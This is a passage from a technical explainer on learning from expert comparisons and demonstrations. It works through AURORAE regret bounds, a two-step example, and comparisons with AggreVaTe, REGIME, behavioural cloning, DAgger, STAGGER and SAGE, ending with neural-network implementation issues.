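The second part, summed over all episodes, is $\text{Adv}_T$. In the first part, the expected losses of each copy add up to half its one-step regret, because the agent executes only one action of each pair. The one-step theorem bounds that regret, and adding the bounds for all $H$ copies gives the factor $H$.

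The advantage term can't be negative, because the expert's value in a state is the average value-to-go of the actions it might take there, and an average can't exceed the maximum.

If some action in every state beats the expert's policy by more than $\alpha_0$, then $\text{Adv}_T$ exceeds $\alpha_0HT$. The other term's average over episodes shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so the agent eventually outperforms the expert by at least $\alpha_0H$ per episode. But if we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees an improvement only once $T$ exceeds $K\beta/\alpha_0^2$. This is about 4.5 million episodes for three actions, an advantage of 0.05 and the earlier $\beta$ of about 3,780.

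### An example with two steps

Suppose an agent first goes left or right, then takes a second action, and only the second action earns a reward. On the left, the expert takes an action that gives 0.4, although another gives 0.6. On the right, the expert takes the better action, which gives 0.5 rather than 0.3. The expert goes left and earns 0.4.

If the expert takes over after the first step, left is worth 0.4 and right is worth 0.5. A labeller who judges the first step this way therefore prefers right, even though the expert would go left. The next table applies the derivation to each possible episode.

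| Episode | Reward | Loss at step 0 | Loss at step 1 | Advantage term | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, then 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| left, then 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| right, then 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| right, then 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The regret in each row is the sum of the two losses minus the advantage term. AURORAE learns to avoid losses, so it ends up going right and earning 0.5, which is 0.1 more than the expert earns but less than the optimum of 0.6. The best episode starts by going left, but that step counts as a mistake because the answers are based on the expert taking over afterwards, and the expert would miss the higher reward available there.

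More comparisons of the same kind would not help. The agent sometimes goes left while exploring, so its second copy can learn to choose the action worth 0.6 there. The first copy will still prefer right, because the answers it learns from are based on what the expert would do after going left, and the expert would choose the action worth 0.4.

### A second round

The agent can do better if the labeller now judges each action assuming that the improved policy takes over afterwards. That policy goes right at the fork, but from the left state it would choose the reward of 0.6. Left is then worth 0.6 and right 0.5, so the labeller's answers favour left. After this second round, the agent goes left and earns 0.6.

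This works only if the agent learns what to do in the left state before it stops going there, which it does in the example. With the linear link, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 600 comparisons to detect the difference of 0.1 at the fork and 150 to detect the difference of 0.2 on the left. Each copy draws its two actions independently, so about half of its queries compare different actions. The first copy therefore needs about 1,200 queries, and the agent goes left in half of those episodes. That allows about 300 useful comparisons in the left state, twice the 150 needed. If the difference at the fork had been easier to detect, the agent might have stopped going left too early and needed a third round.

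This procedure is a form of policy iteration, a standard method that repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it. Suppose each round finds the best action in every state. After the first round, the policy is optimal at the last step, because nothing follows that step. After the second, it is optimal at the last two steps, and after $H$ rounds it is optimal at every step.

But each round needs new answers. "Right is better" is correct under the expert's continuation but wrong under the improved one, so the agent must discard that answer. It can keep its answers about the last step, where the continuation makes no difference. In the worst case, the first step needs $H$ rounds, the second $H-1$, and so on, so the agent has to train a copy $H(H+1)/2$ times. For ten steps, that is 55 times instead of 10. The labeller also has to predict the behaviour of a policy that is no longer the expert's,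 and will probably need to see sample runs of it.

Ross and Bagnell analyse a similar procedure for agents that observe costs. Their algorithm NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration) starts from states drawn from a fixed distribution, tries an action and then lets the current learner continue. In the limit, it does as well as any policy in its class that visits the same distribution of states. In the example, the states that the expert visits would be enough, since the optimal policy also goes left. If the best route started on the right, where the expert never goes, those states would not provide this guarantee.

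### What comparisons replace

AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) achieved the same kind of improvement over an expert in 2014. Ross and Bagnell describe it using costs, which are negated rewards. In each episode, the agent follows its current policy up to a randomly chosen step and tries an action. The expert then takes control until the episode ends, and the agent records the total reward from that action onwards. After many episodes, the agent trains a policy to choose actions with high recorded totals. It then repeats the process with the new policy, adding the new records to the old ones.

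AggreVaTe would record 0.4 for left and 0.5 for right at the fork, because the expert finishes both runs. Like AURORAE, it would therefore go right and miss the 0.6 for the same reason.

Ross and Bagnell's guarantee does not include this improvement. They show that the learned policy eventually does nearly as well as the expert, provided that the policy class contains good enough policies. Their proof uses the performance difference lemma but then discards the advantage term by replacing the expert's own value in each state with the value of the best available action.

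*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017), a later version for neural networks, also proves that the learned policy beats the expert, by at least $\epsilon_N$ minus an error that shrinks as the number of iterations $N$ grows. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average amount per step by which the best policy in the class improves on the expert's choices, measured by the outcome if the expert takes all later steps. Multiplied by $H$, it corresponds to $\text{Adv}_T/T$. Sun and colleagues also report policies that outperformed imperfect experts in simulated robot control. The paper on AURORAE contains no experiments, so its claim of outperforming the expert rests on the proof.

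AggreVaTe needs a numerical reward and an expert who can take control and finish the episode. AURORAE replaces both with comparisons, and it never observes which action the expert would take. The agent still has to run its own policy to reach the states it asks about, and the labeller has to predict the consequences of each action, which AggreVaTe observes by letting the expert finish the episode. If labellers cannot predict these consequences and have to watch the expert finish each run, AURORAE loses much of its practical advantage.

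A comparison also carries less information than a precise reward. Nothing at the fork depends on chance, so AggreVaTe needs only one run in each direction, instead of about 600 noisy comparisons, to learn that right is better by 0.1. However, Ross and Bagnell point out that estimating the value of a single action can take an entire episode. AURORAE can collect a comparison at every step, so one episode can provide up to $H$ of them.

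Both methods can fail when the expert is much more skilled than the agent. Ross and Bagnell describe a driver who takes a short, narrow road beside a cliff. No policy in the agent's class can drive that road safely, but some can handle a longer, safer one. The narrow road looks better when judged by how the expert would continue, so the agent takes it and eventually falls off. Theorem 4 excludes this case by assuming that the function class contains the expert's true preferences at every step, so the agent can eventually learn to steer, though it may still take the narrow road before then.

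### Answers that stay in one step

AURORAE does not share what it learns between steps. If the same state can occur at steps 3 and 4, copy 4 learns nothing from the answers that copy 3 received. One reason to keep the copies separate is that value-to-go depends on how many steps remain, so an action with delayed rewards is worth less near the end. But the preferences at neighbouring steps will often be similar.

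A designer could instead run a single copy of AURORA for all $HT$ decisions and include the step number in the context. The one-step bound would then give regret of order $\sqrt{KHT\beta'}$, where $\beta'$ is the threshold for the shared function class. If $\beta'$ is about as large as $\beta$, the bound grows as $\sqrt H$ instead of $H$. If the functions needed at different steps are unrelated, $\beta'$ grows in proportion to $H$, and the bound again grows as $H$. Sekhari and colleagues don't analyse this variant, but their derivation appears to carry over, because AURORA accepts contexts in any order.

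### Bad actions during learning

After a query, AURORAE executes one of the two actions at random, even if the expert has said it is the worse one, so when the actions differ, the agent takes an inferior one at least half the time. In a task of several steps, a bad action can leave the agent in a bad state for the rest of the episode, whereas in a one-step problem it affects only that step.

If actions are judged by the expert's continuation, executing the one the expert preferred would never be worse on average, because the better action wins at least half of its comparisons. The gain is small when the answers are noisy. At the fork, where right wins 55% of the time under the linear link, executing the preferred action reduces the average loss per comparison from 0.05 to 0.045.

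Asking about actions without executing them would be a greater improvement. While the car brakes, the expert can compare braking with driving off a cliff. Theorem 4 doesn't cover an agent that executes one action and asks about two others, but the form of feedback allows such an agent.

### Values that exceed the range

Sekhari and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so value-to-go can reach $H$, but they also assume that every preference function stays between −1 and 1. As stated, the theorem therefore covers only tasks in which no two actions in the same state differ by more than 1 in value-to-go.

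The simplest remedy is to divide all values by $H$, which also divides the gap by $H$. The table shows how this changes the bounds if $\beta$ stays the same. It gives regret in the original units and omits constants and logarithms.

| | Differences at most 1 | Differences up to $H$, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, without using the gap | $H\sqrt{KT\beta}$ | $H^2\sqrt{KT\beta}$ |
| Regret, using the gap | $HK^2\beta^2d_\Delta/\Delta$ | $H^3K^2\beta^2d_\Delta/\Delta$ |
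| Queries, using the gap | $HK^3\beta^3d_\Delta^2/\Delta^2$ | $H^3K^3\beta^3d_\Delta^2/\Delta^2$ |

Keeping $\beta$ the same assumes that the expert's answers depend on the rescaled differences, which makes the answers less reliable. With ten steps and a linear link, a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.01, and the better action wins 50.5% of the time instead of 55%. The number of comparisons of one pair needed under Hoeffding's inequality then rises from about 600 to about 60,000.

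If the expert's answers instead follow the logistic link applied to the original differences, rescaling does not change them. But the link is almost flat at a difference of 10, so the smallest curvature of the loss falls from 0.197 to about 0.00045, and the main part of $\beta$ rises by a factor of about 145,000. The number of answers needed to remove a wrong function rises even more, because the squared differences between functions also shrink by a factor of 100.

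These calculations assume the worst case, in which one action can lose the reward for the whole episode. In many tasks a good expert can recover from a single mistake, so the values of two actions in the same state differ by much less than $H$. A designer who knows a smaller limit can divide by it instead of $H$. But the gap is also likely to be small in such tasks. If the expert can make up for almost any first reply, that reply hardly affects the value-to-go, and the agent needs many comparisons to find the best one.

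### Collecting first and asking later

AURORAE needs an expert available at every step of every episode. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) instead presents REGIME, an algorithm that collects all its trajectories before requesting any comparisons between them. It assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with unknown weights, and that comparisons of whole trajectories follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

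REGIME first explores without feedback until it can predict how actions lead from state to state. It then looks for the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that the pairs chosen so far have not covered. It adds this pair to a list and repeats the search until the list is complete. Next, it runs each pair on the list and shows labellers the resulting pairs of trajectories. It estimates the weights from their answers, then finds the policy with the highest estimated reward.

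This arrangement has practical benefits. Many labellers can work in parallel, nobody has to wait for the agent, and the same trajectories can serve to learn several different rewards. It also reduces the number of answers. Let $S$ be the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. Leaving out the horizon and some constants, REGIME needs about $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ answers. Zhan and colleagues compare this with an earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and co-workers, which needs

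$$\frac{S^2Kd+\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The extra term is the cost of learning how the environment behaves, and REGIME pays it in trajectories instead of human answers.

The size of the saving depends on $\kappa$, the measure of saturation. For trajectories, $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the largest possible total reward. Suppose there are 100 states, 4 actions and 10 features. If the total reward is at most 1, $\kappa$ is about 5, and the formulas give about $2{,}600/\varepsilon^2$ answers for REGIME and $403{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ for the earlier algorithm. If the total can reach 10, $\kappa$ is about 22,000 and both algorithms need about 49 billion$/\varepsilon^2$. The saving is then negligible because nearly all the answers are needed to overcome saturation.

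To reduce this problem, Zhan and colleagues propose a second version in which labellers compare single actions. The number of answers needed then grows exponentially with the largest loss from one wrong action, which can be much smaller than the total reward of an episode. If the total reward can reach 20 but the largest single loss is 2, $\kappa$ drops from about 485 million to about 9.5.

Sekhari and colleagues describe this setting as the same as theirs, but the labellers in Zhan and colleagues' model judge each action by what would happen if all later actions were optimal. At the fork, these labellers would prefer left, worth 0.6, to right, worth 0.5, so the agent would find the optimum in one round. But they would have to know that 0.6 is available on the left, which the expert's behaviour doesn't show. Labellers in the two models are certain to have the same preferences only if the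 expert acts optimally after the first choice.

REGIME also lacks two advantages of AURORAE. It fixes the number of questions in advance, so it can't stop early when one action is clearly better. And it chooses its exploratory policies without regard to reward, so nothing limits how badly they perform. Poor performance matters little in a simulator but is a serious drawback if real users or equipment are involved.

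A later approach lets the agent use feedback between batches. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) collects pairs of trajectories in batches and uses optimal experimental design, a statistical method for choosing informative measurements, to decide which pairs to show labellers. Labellers can still answer each batch in parallel. The agent explores by adding randomness, which avoids the difficult computations of methods that search for the most optimistic plausible reward. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove bounds on the regret during learning and on the quality of the final policy, whereas REGIME's guarantee covers only the final policy. They report that their method was competitive with reinforcement learning from rewards while using few queries. However, their labellers compare whole trajectories, which brings back the temporal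 credit assignment problem.

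## Choosing between comparisons and demonstrations

A designer who has a competent expert may not need comparisons, because the expert can perform the task and behavioural cloning can turn the recordings into a policy. Recent theory has considerably narrowed the usual objection to cloning, which is that it performs poorly on long tasks, so the agent has to consult the expert during training.

### How cloning fails

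A cloned policy learns only from states that the expert visited. After one mistake, the agent may be in a state that no recording contains, and it is then likely to make another. For example, if the expert always drove in the middle of the lane, the recordings don't show how to steer back from the kerb.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the classical estimate of the damage. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ in an episode, $R$ the largest possible total, and $n$ the number of recorded episodes. Suppose the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ picks the wrong action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the expert's states. It then goes wrong in at most a fraction $H\epsilon$ of episodes, and each of these loses at most $R$, so

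$$J(\pi_e)-J(\hat\pi)\le RH\epsilon.$$

For a finite class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, $\epsilon$ is at most on the order of $\log|\Pi|/n$. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, $R$ equals the horizon $H$, and the shortfall grows with $H^2$.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each correct step earns 1 point, and a mistake forfeits the points for that step and all later ones. An error rate of 0.1% per step then loses about 4.9 points per episode on average. If a mistake forfeited only the point for its own step, the same error rate would lose 0.1 points.

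DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects the missing data. The agent runs its own policy, and the expert labels each state the agent reaches with the action the expert would take there. The agent adds these labeled states to its data, retrains and repeats. It can therefore learn how to recover after it has drifted.

How much this helps depends on how costly a mistake is when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The recoverability parameter measures the worst case:

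$$\mu=\max_{x,a,h}\Big(Q_h^{\pi_e}(x,\pi_e(x))-Q_h^{\pi_e}(x,a)\Big).$$

DAgger's shortfall is at most on the order of $\mu H\log|\Pi|/n$. If the expert can easily correct any drift, $\mu$ may be about 1. On a road beside a cliff, $\mu$ can be as large as $R$. In that case, DAgger's guarantee is no better than the classical one for cloning.

### The price per trajectory

Foster and colleagues show that the classical estimate is too pessimistic for a common form of cloning. The learner chooses the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, which means minimising the log loss:

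$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h}\log\frac{1}{\pi_h(a_h^i\mid x_h^i)}.$$

If the expert is deterministic and its policy is in $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_e)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon no longer appears, except through $R$ and the size of the class. To see why, suppose every policy in the class is deterministic and the learner picks one that agrees with all the recordings. If a policy would disagree with the expert at least once in a fraction $q$ of episodes, it agrees with all $n$ recordings with probability $(1-q)^n\le e^{-qn}$. By a union bound over the class, the probability that some policy with $q>\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ agrees with all the recordings is at most $\delta$.

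Until the first disagreement, the agent and the expert visit the same states, so $q$ is also the fraction of the agent's own episodes that contain a disagreement. The other episodes lose nothing, so the shortfall is at most $Rq$. The classical argument gets an extra factor of $H$ because it combines two worst cases that cannot both occur. It bounds the error rate per step as if errors filled whole episodes, then bounds the loss as if each error ruined a different episode.

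This proof requires the learner to agree perfectly with the recordings. If training ends slightly short of perfect agreement, the factor of $H$ can return for a learner that only counts mistakes. The log loss avoids this problem and also works for experts who randomize their actions.

For a million policies, a 5% risk of failure and a shortfall of at most a tenth of $R$, the theorem requires 1,400 recorded episodes and the simple argument requires 168. Both numbers, calculated here from the formulas, hold for any horizon.

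The size of the policy class can reintroduce a dependence on the horizon $H$. If a single network acts at every step, $\log|\Pi|$ need not grow with $H$, but if the learner trains a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ is a sum of $H$ terms. In the next table, $L$ is the logarithm of the number of policies, counted for the whole task in the first column and for a single step in the second. The table omits constants and smaller logarithms.

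| Shortfall with a deterministic expert | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, total reward at most $R$ | $RL/n$ | $RHL/n$ |
| Cloning, reward up to 1 per step | $HL/n$ | $H^2L/n$ |
| DAgger | $\mu HL/n$ | $\mu HL/n$ |

With a separate policy for each step, DAgger's bound has $\mu$ in place of $R$, which can be a large improvement. With one policy shared across steps and rewards at every step, its bound is better only if $\mu$ is well below 1. Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can improve on cloning for every policy class. Their example has two states, two actions, two policies and $\mu=1$, and every method falls short of the expert by at least the order of $H/n$.

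An expert who acts at random is harder to copy. The shortfall is then of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}}+\frac{R\log n\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ adds up the average squared advantage of the expert's own actions over the episode. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never exceeds $R^2$. In the worst case, the shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, and interaction cannot improve on that in general either.

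The guarantee also weakens if the class doesn't contain the expert's policy, as often happens when a small network copies a person. If even the best policy in the class errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the expert's states, a learner that counts mistakes can again lose $RH\epsilon$. Foster and colleagues leave open how much interaction helps in this case.

Their experiments avoid the problem by using the same neural network design for the expert and the learner. They scaled rewards so that the expert averaged about 1 at every horizon. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 in Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the shortfall hardly changed, and in the Atari game BeamRider it fell slightly with longer horizons. It rose a little in a driving game and clearly in a task where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. Longer bracket strings need a more complex policy, and the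 norms of the expert's weights did grow with the horizon.

These results support the claim about the horizon, but squared error worked about as well as log loss in the walking and driving tasks. The experiments tested only cloning, so only the proofs support the claim that interaction does not help.

### The price per labelled state

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024; revised December 2025) measures the expert's work by the number of labelled states instead of the number of trajectories. Its algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy for one episode, picks one visited state at random for the expert to label with an action, and updates the policy before the next episode. If the expert labelled the whole episode, they would provide $H$ labels before the policy could change.

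With $N$ labels, STAGGER's shortfall is at most

$$\mu H\,\frac{\log|\Pi|+2\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

Let $C\ge1$ be the price of an interactive label relative to one recorded state and action. The money for $N$ interactive labels would buy $CN/H$ recorded episodes, from which cloning would achieve a shortfall of the order of $RH\log|\Pi|/(CN)$. STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$. (Li and Zhang print the definition of $\mu$ with its sign reversed, but their result needs the version given above.)

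Suppose $H=R=100$ and $\mu=2$, and the class contains a million policies. The budget covers 1,000 recorded episodes, or 100,000 recorded actions. The table gives the two shortfalls without constants or the term for the risk of failure.

| Relative price $C$ | Interactive labels | Shortfall, STAGGER | Shortfall, cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 0.14 | 1.38 |
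| 50 | 2,000 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.76 | 1.38 |

The two methods break even at $C=R/\mu=50$. Beside a cliff, where $\mu=100$, they break even at $C=1$, so interaction has no advantage at any realistic value of $C$.

This is consistent with the earlier lower bound, which counts episodes. STAGGER runs a new episode for every label, so at $C=5$ it runs 20,000 episodes, while cloning uses 1,000. Li and Zhang assume that running the agent costs nothing, which is reasonable in a simulator but not for a robot that wears out or can hurt someone. They also show that a version of DAgger with whole-episode labels can match cloning's rate without assuming anything about recoverability.

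In tests on four simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 1,000 steps per episode, STAGGER performed better and more consistently than cloning when their labels cost the same. With half as many labels, it still matched or beat cloning on several tasks, and on Walker the results suggest a benefit even at $C=3$. The gains were smaller for Ant and Hopper. All four robots have continuous actions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

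### Comparisons against a reliable expert

Comparisons are an inefficient way to copy a reliable expert. One action label shows which action to take in a state, whereas a majority vote needs about 154 comparisons to identify the better of two actions whose values differ by 0.4 under the logistic link. In that case, comparisons break even only if a label costs about 154 times as much as a comparison.

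Much of this advantage comes from the expert's reliability, though, because few comparisons would be needed if they were error-free too. If the expert's action labels are instead as noisy as the comparisons, the expert chooses each reply with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the expert names the good reply 46% of the time, the middling one 31% and the poor one 23%. Using Hoeffding's inequality to establish that the good reply is best then takes about 259 labels, while comparing it with each of the others takes 154 and 53 comparisons, or 207 in total. With only two replies, such a label is the same as a comparison.

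The same caution applies to comparing rates, which depend on the expert and the problem. Cloning's shortfall shrinks as $1/n$ when the expert is deterministic, but only as $1/\sqrt n$ when the expert acts at random. AURORA's average regret per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ in the worst case, and roughly as $1/T$ if there is a fixed gap between the best action and the others.

Action labels suit tasks in which mistakes are easy to correct. If the expert always takes the best action, the gap cannot exceed $\mu$, so a small $\mu$ strengthens STAGGER's guarantee but means the learner needs more comparisons to tell the actions apart. A single wrong choice does little harm in these tasks, so the designer may not need to identify the best action everywhere.

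### Comparisons against a flawed expert

Cloning, DAgger and STAGGER all aim to reproduce the expert's actions, so the agent can at best match the expert. Li and Zhang list this as a limitation of their method. An agent that learns from comparisons of value-to-go can outperform the expert, as when it learned to ask the clarifying question instead of copying the expert's abandoned repair procedure.

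Comparisons can correct an expert's mistake only if the labeller can see it. An expert who starts a procedure because they wrongly believe they will finish it will probably also prefer it in a comparison. Comparisons therefore help with errors of habit or execution, where the expert's judgement is better than their performance, but not with errors of judgement.

Foster and colleagues give another example where information about value helps. It has two steps, and the expert's behaviour is random and complicated, but the values of its actions are simple. A learner that is given these values in its own states matches the expert after a few episodes. Methods that use only actions and choose a policy from the given class need a number of episodes proportional to the complexity of the expert's behaviour. Adding values to the expert's recordings does not help, because the learner needs them in the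 states it reaches itself. AURORAE's comparisons give noisy information about the same values in the learner's own states, so they may help in a similar way, although the proof does not cover them.

Sometimes nobody can perform the task well enough to be imitated. A passenger who cannot drive may still be able to say which of two ways of braking was smoother. Comparisons may then be the only feedback available, however much effort they take to collect.

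The main limitation of comparisons is that the labeller can choose only between actions the agent proposes. This makes no difference if the agent picks from three fixed replies. But if the agent writes free text, only a demonstration can supply a reply that the agent would never have produced.

### Active asking with action labels

Unlike cloning, AURORA chooses when to query the expert and receives comparisons. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents a companion algorithm, SAGE, which also chooses when to query but receives action labels. SAGE can therefore be used to separate the effects of the two differences.

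SAGE predicts the probability that the expert will name each action. Like AURORA, it keeps a version space, and it computes the largest distance between its current prediction and that of any function in the space. It queries the expert for a label if the gap between the two highest probabilities is at most a fixed multiple of this distance. For the linear link the multiple is 2, so with predicted probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, SAGE queries the expert if the prediction could be off by 0.15 or more. It plays the action with the highest predicted probability whether or not it queries the expert.

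The next table compares the guarantees for a finite function class $\mathcal F$, omitting constants and minor logarithmic factors. The worst-case entry for SAGE follows from its general bound.

| | SAGE, action labels | AURORA, comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Regret with a gap | $\log\lvert\mathcal F\rvert/\Delta$ | $K^2\beta^2d/\Delta$ |
| Queries with a gap | $d\log\lvert\mathcal F\rvert/\Delta^2$ | $K^3\beta^3d^2/\Delta^2$ |
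| Regret in the worst case | $\sqrt{T\log\lvert\mathcal F\rvert}$ | $\sqrt{KT\beta}$ |

These bounds are comparable only in their general form, because SAGE's gap is a difference in probability and its regret counts wrong labels, while AURORA measures both in terms of value.

Both algorithms stop querying after a number of queries that grows as $1/\Delta^2$, so the reduction in queries from active querying does not depend on the type of feedback, but regret does. An action label is equally informative whatever the agent does, so SAGE can always take the action it estimates to be best. A comparison gives information only about the two actions shown, so AURORA sometimes has to show inferior actions. This is why the eluder dimension $d$ appears in AURORA's regret bound but not in SAGE's.

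For tasks of several steps, RAVIOLI runs one copy of SAGE per step. The expert needs to be confident only in the states visited by RAVIOLI's target, the policy that always takes the expert's most probable action. This allows for a human driver who may be sure what to do on an ordinary road but unsure in an emergency that good driving would have avoided. AURORAE's gap-dependent theorem, by contrast, requires a clear best action in every state.

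RAVIOLI targets the expert's most probable action, so it can remove the expert's random errors but not habitual ones. Sekhari and colleagues prove that, in one example, any method that learns only from noisy demonstrations needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes to do the same, even though the expert is right more often than wrong at every step.

Suppose, for example, that the expert chooses correctly between two actions 62.5% of the time, and only 20 correct choices in a row earn a reward of 1. The expert then succeeds in about one episode in 12,000, so recordings of the expert contain almost no successful runs. But if the agent can follow the correct path as far as it has learned it and ask the expert for the next action, a modest number of labels per step is enough to learn the rest.

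Foster and colleagues' much better rate for random experts does not contradict this, because they measure the agent against the noisy expert's own average reward. In the illustration, that average is almost zero, so the agent can easily match it.

Comparisons that assume the expert takes the remaining actions would also fail here. The expert completes the remaining 19 steps with a probability of about 0.00013 after a correct first action, and never after a wrong one. Detecting that difference under the logistic link would take about 1.4 billion comparisons. The labeller would have to assume a better continuation than the expert's, as in the earlier multi-round procedure.

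Sekhari and colleagues tested a neural version of their method on Cart Pole, where an agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The method learned more slowly per episode than DAgger, which queries the expert at every step, but it used far fewer queries. The single expert in this test gave correct answers throughout the part of the track that the optimal policy uses, so the test is better evidence that the method saves queries than that it copes with noise. Tests with up to five experts, each competent on only part of the track, were harder, and querying selectively did better than querying these noisy experts at every step.

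### Recordings first, questions later

Recorded demonstrations and interactive questions have complementary weaknesses. Li and Zhang use both in WARM-STAGGER, which first discards every policy that contradicts a recording and then runs STAGGER with the rest. Its guarantee is about as good as the better of the guarantees for cloning and STAGGER, except that the cloning term uses a larger measure of the policy class.

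WARM-STAGGER can also do much better than either cloning or STAGGER alone, as a constructed example shows. An expert moves along a cliff edge, where any wrong action is fatal, and occasionally slips onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, and an agent that has not learned the way out stays there. The expert never enters the rest area, so cloning never learns how to leave it. STAGGER starts without recordings and keeps falling off the cliff before it can learn much. WARM-STAGGER learns the cliff edge from recordings and then needs only a few labels for the rest area.

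In simulations averaged over 200 runs, WARM-STAGGER with 800 recorded actions needed far fewer labels than either method alone. With only 200 recorded actions, it first had to explore the cliff edge. On the MuJoCo robots, it did better than both methods when interactive labels cost twice as much as recorded ones, provided a suitable share of the budget went to recordings.

This evidence concerns action labels, but an agent that learns from comparisons, as in AURORAE, faces the same difficulty at the start because it also learns only about the states it reaches. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on demonstrations before using people's rankings of its outputs.

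However, a designer who adds comparisons should not copy WARM-STAGGER's first step, which discards every policy that contradicts the recordings. This would rule out policies that ask the clarifying question, so the agent could not outperform the expert. The agent can safely use the recordings to decide where to start and which actions to propose first, and rule out actions based on the answers to comparisons.

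The recordings also don't show where the expert is wrong. Suppose there are 100 unrelated contexts and the expert errs in five. Testing one alternative in each context, with a difference of 0.4, takes about 15,400 comparisons, of which only 770 concern the errors. Fewer would be enough if the preference function generalised across contexts, or if the designer already knew where the expert tends to err.

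### Ranked demonstrations

A designer can also ask people to rank recorded demonstrations from worst to best. The learner fits a reward function that gives higher-ranked episodes a higher total reward, then looks for a policy that achieves an even higher total. Ten ranked episodes provide 45 pairs for comparison. T-REX (2019) works this way, and D-REX (2020) produces the ranking automatically by adding increasing amounts of noise to a cloned policy. Sekhari and colleagues cite both as outperforming their demonstrators in experiments.

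In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study how to infer a reward function from several imperfect demonstrators. They prove that reward functions fitted to rankings can remain wrong by a fixed amount even when the demonstrations come arbitrarily close to identifying rewards that make the best policy optimal. The proof uses specially constructed datasets, so it does not show how often this happens in practice.

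Their alternative needs no ranking. For each demonstrator, the designer states an upper limit on how far they fall short of the optimum. The method keeps only reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit, then picks one that separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. This also works when the demonstrators are equally good at different things and so can't be meaningfully ranked.

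Kim and colleagues tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, where zero is ideal. The shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that treats frequent behaviour as good behaviour, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

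In a second test, a small language model was trained to score answers to arithmetic tasks, using demonstrators who each knew one of five tools. With demonstrators for all five tools, the model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75.2% of the time. The standard method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

The evidence against rankings is weaker than these figures may suggest. Kim and colleagues left the ranking method out of their reported results. They say it did worse in the grid, but also that the set-up lacked the strict ordering the method needs. Their own method depends on limits that a designer may not know, and they suggest tuning these by trial and error.

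### A guide to the choice

The table assumes that the designer can estimate how reliable the expert is, how costly mistakes are and what each kind of answer costs.

| Situation | Feedback to collect | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The expert performs well and consistently, and recordings are cheap | Demonstrations, with log-loss cloning | With a shared policy, the error is about $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ |
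| The same expert can also label single states, and mistakes are easy to correct | Demonstrations first, then action labels in the agent's own states | $C$ is well below $R/\mu$, and extra episodes are cheap and safe |
| The expert is usually right but makes random errors | Action labels, requested only when the agent is unsure | Recordings alone may require exponentially many episodes |
| The expert has bad habits, but the labeller can judge consequences | Demonstrations first, then comparisons | The recordings must not rule out actions the expert avoids |
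| Labellers can judge the task but not perform it | Comparisons | The agent must be able to propose good actions itself |
| Actions differ only slightly in value | Action labels if the expert is reliable, otherwise a policy that is good enough | A difference of 0.1 takes about 2,400 comparisons |
| Several demonstrators differ clearly in skill | Ranked demonstrations | The fitted reward needs testing, because it can stay wrong |
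| Several demonstrators are good at different parts of the task | Demonstrations with a limit on each person's shortfall | The designer needs credible limits |

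## Building it with neural networks and paid labellers

The 2023 paper on AURORA and AURORAE reports no experiments, and AURORA as written does not carry over to neural networks. To find the candidate set with a network, it would have to train new weights for each action in each round. Training can get stuck at a poor fit, so failing to find suitable weights for an action does not prove that none exist. The agent might then drop the best action from the candidate set and stop asking for comparisons too early.

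### Substitutes for the version space

Practical methods replace the version space with a number that measures how uncertain the agent is about a pair of actions. One way to get this number is to train an ensemble, for example five networks that learn from the same answers but start from different weights. The agent asks about a pair if the networks disagree about which action is better, so the ensemble works like a version space with five members. But AURORA's guarantee requires the true function to stay in the version space, and nothing ensures that it is among the five trained networks. The networks can all make the same mistake, especially in contexts unlike any in the data, and the agent will then never ask about the pairs they get wrong.

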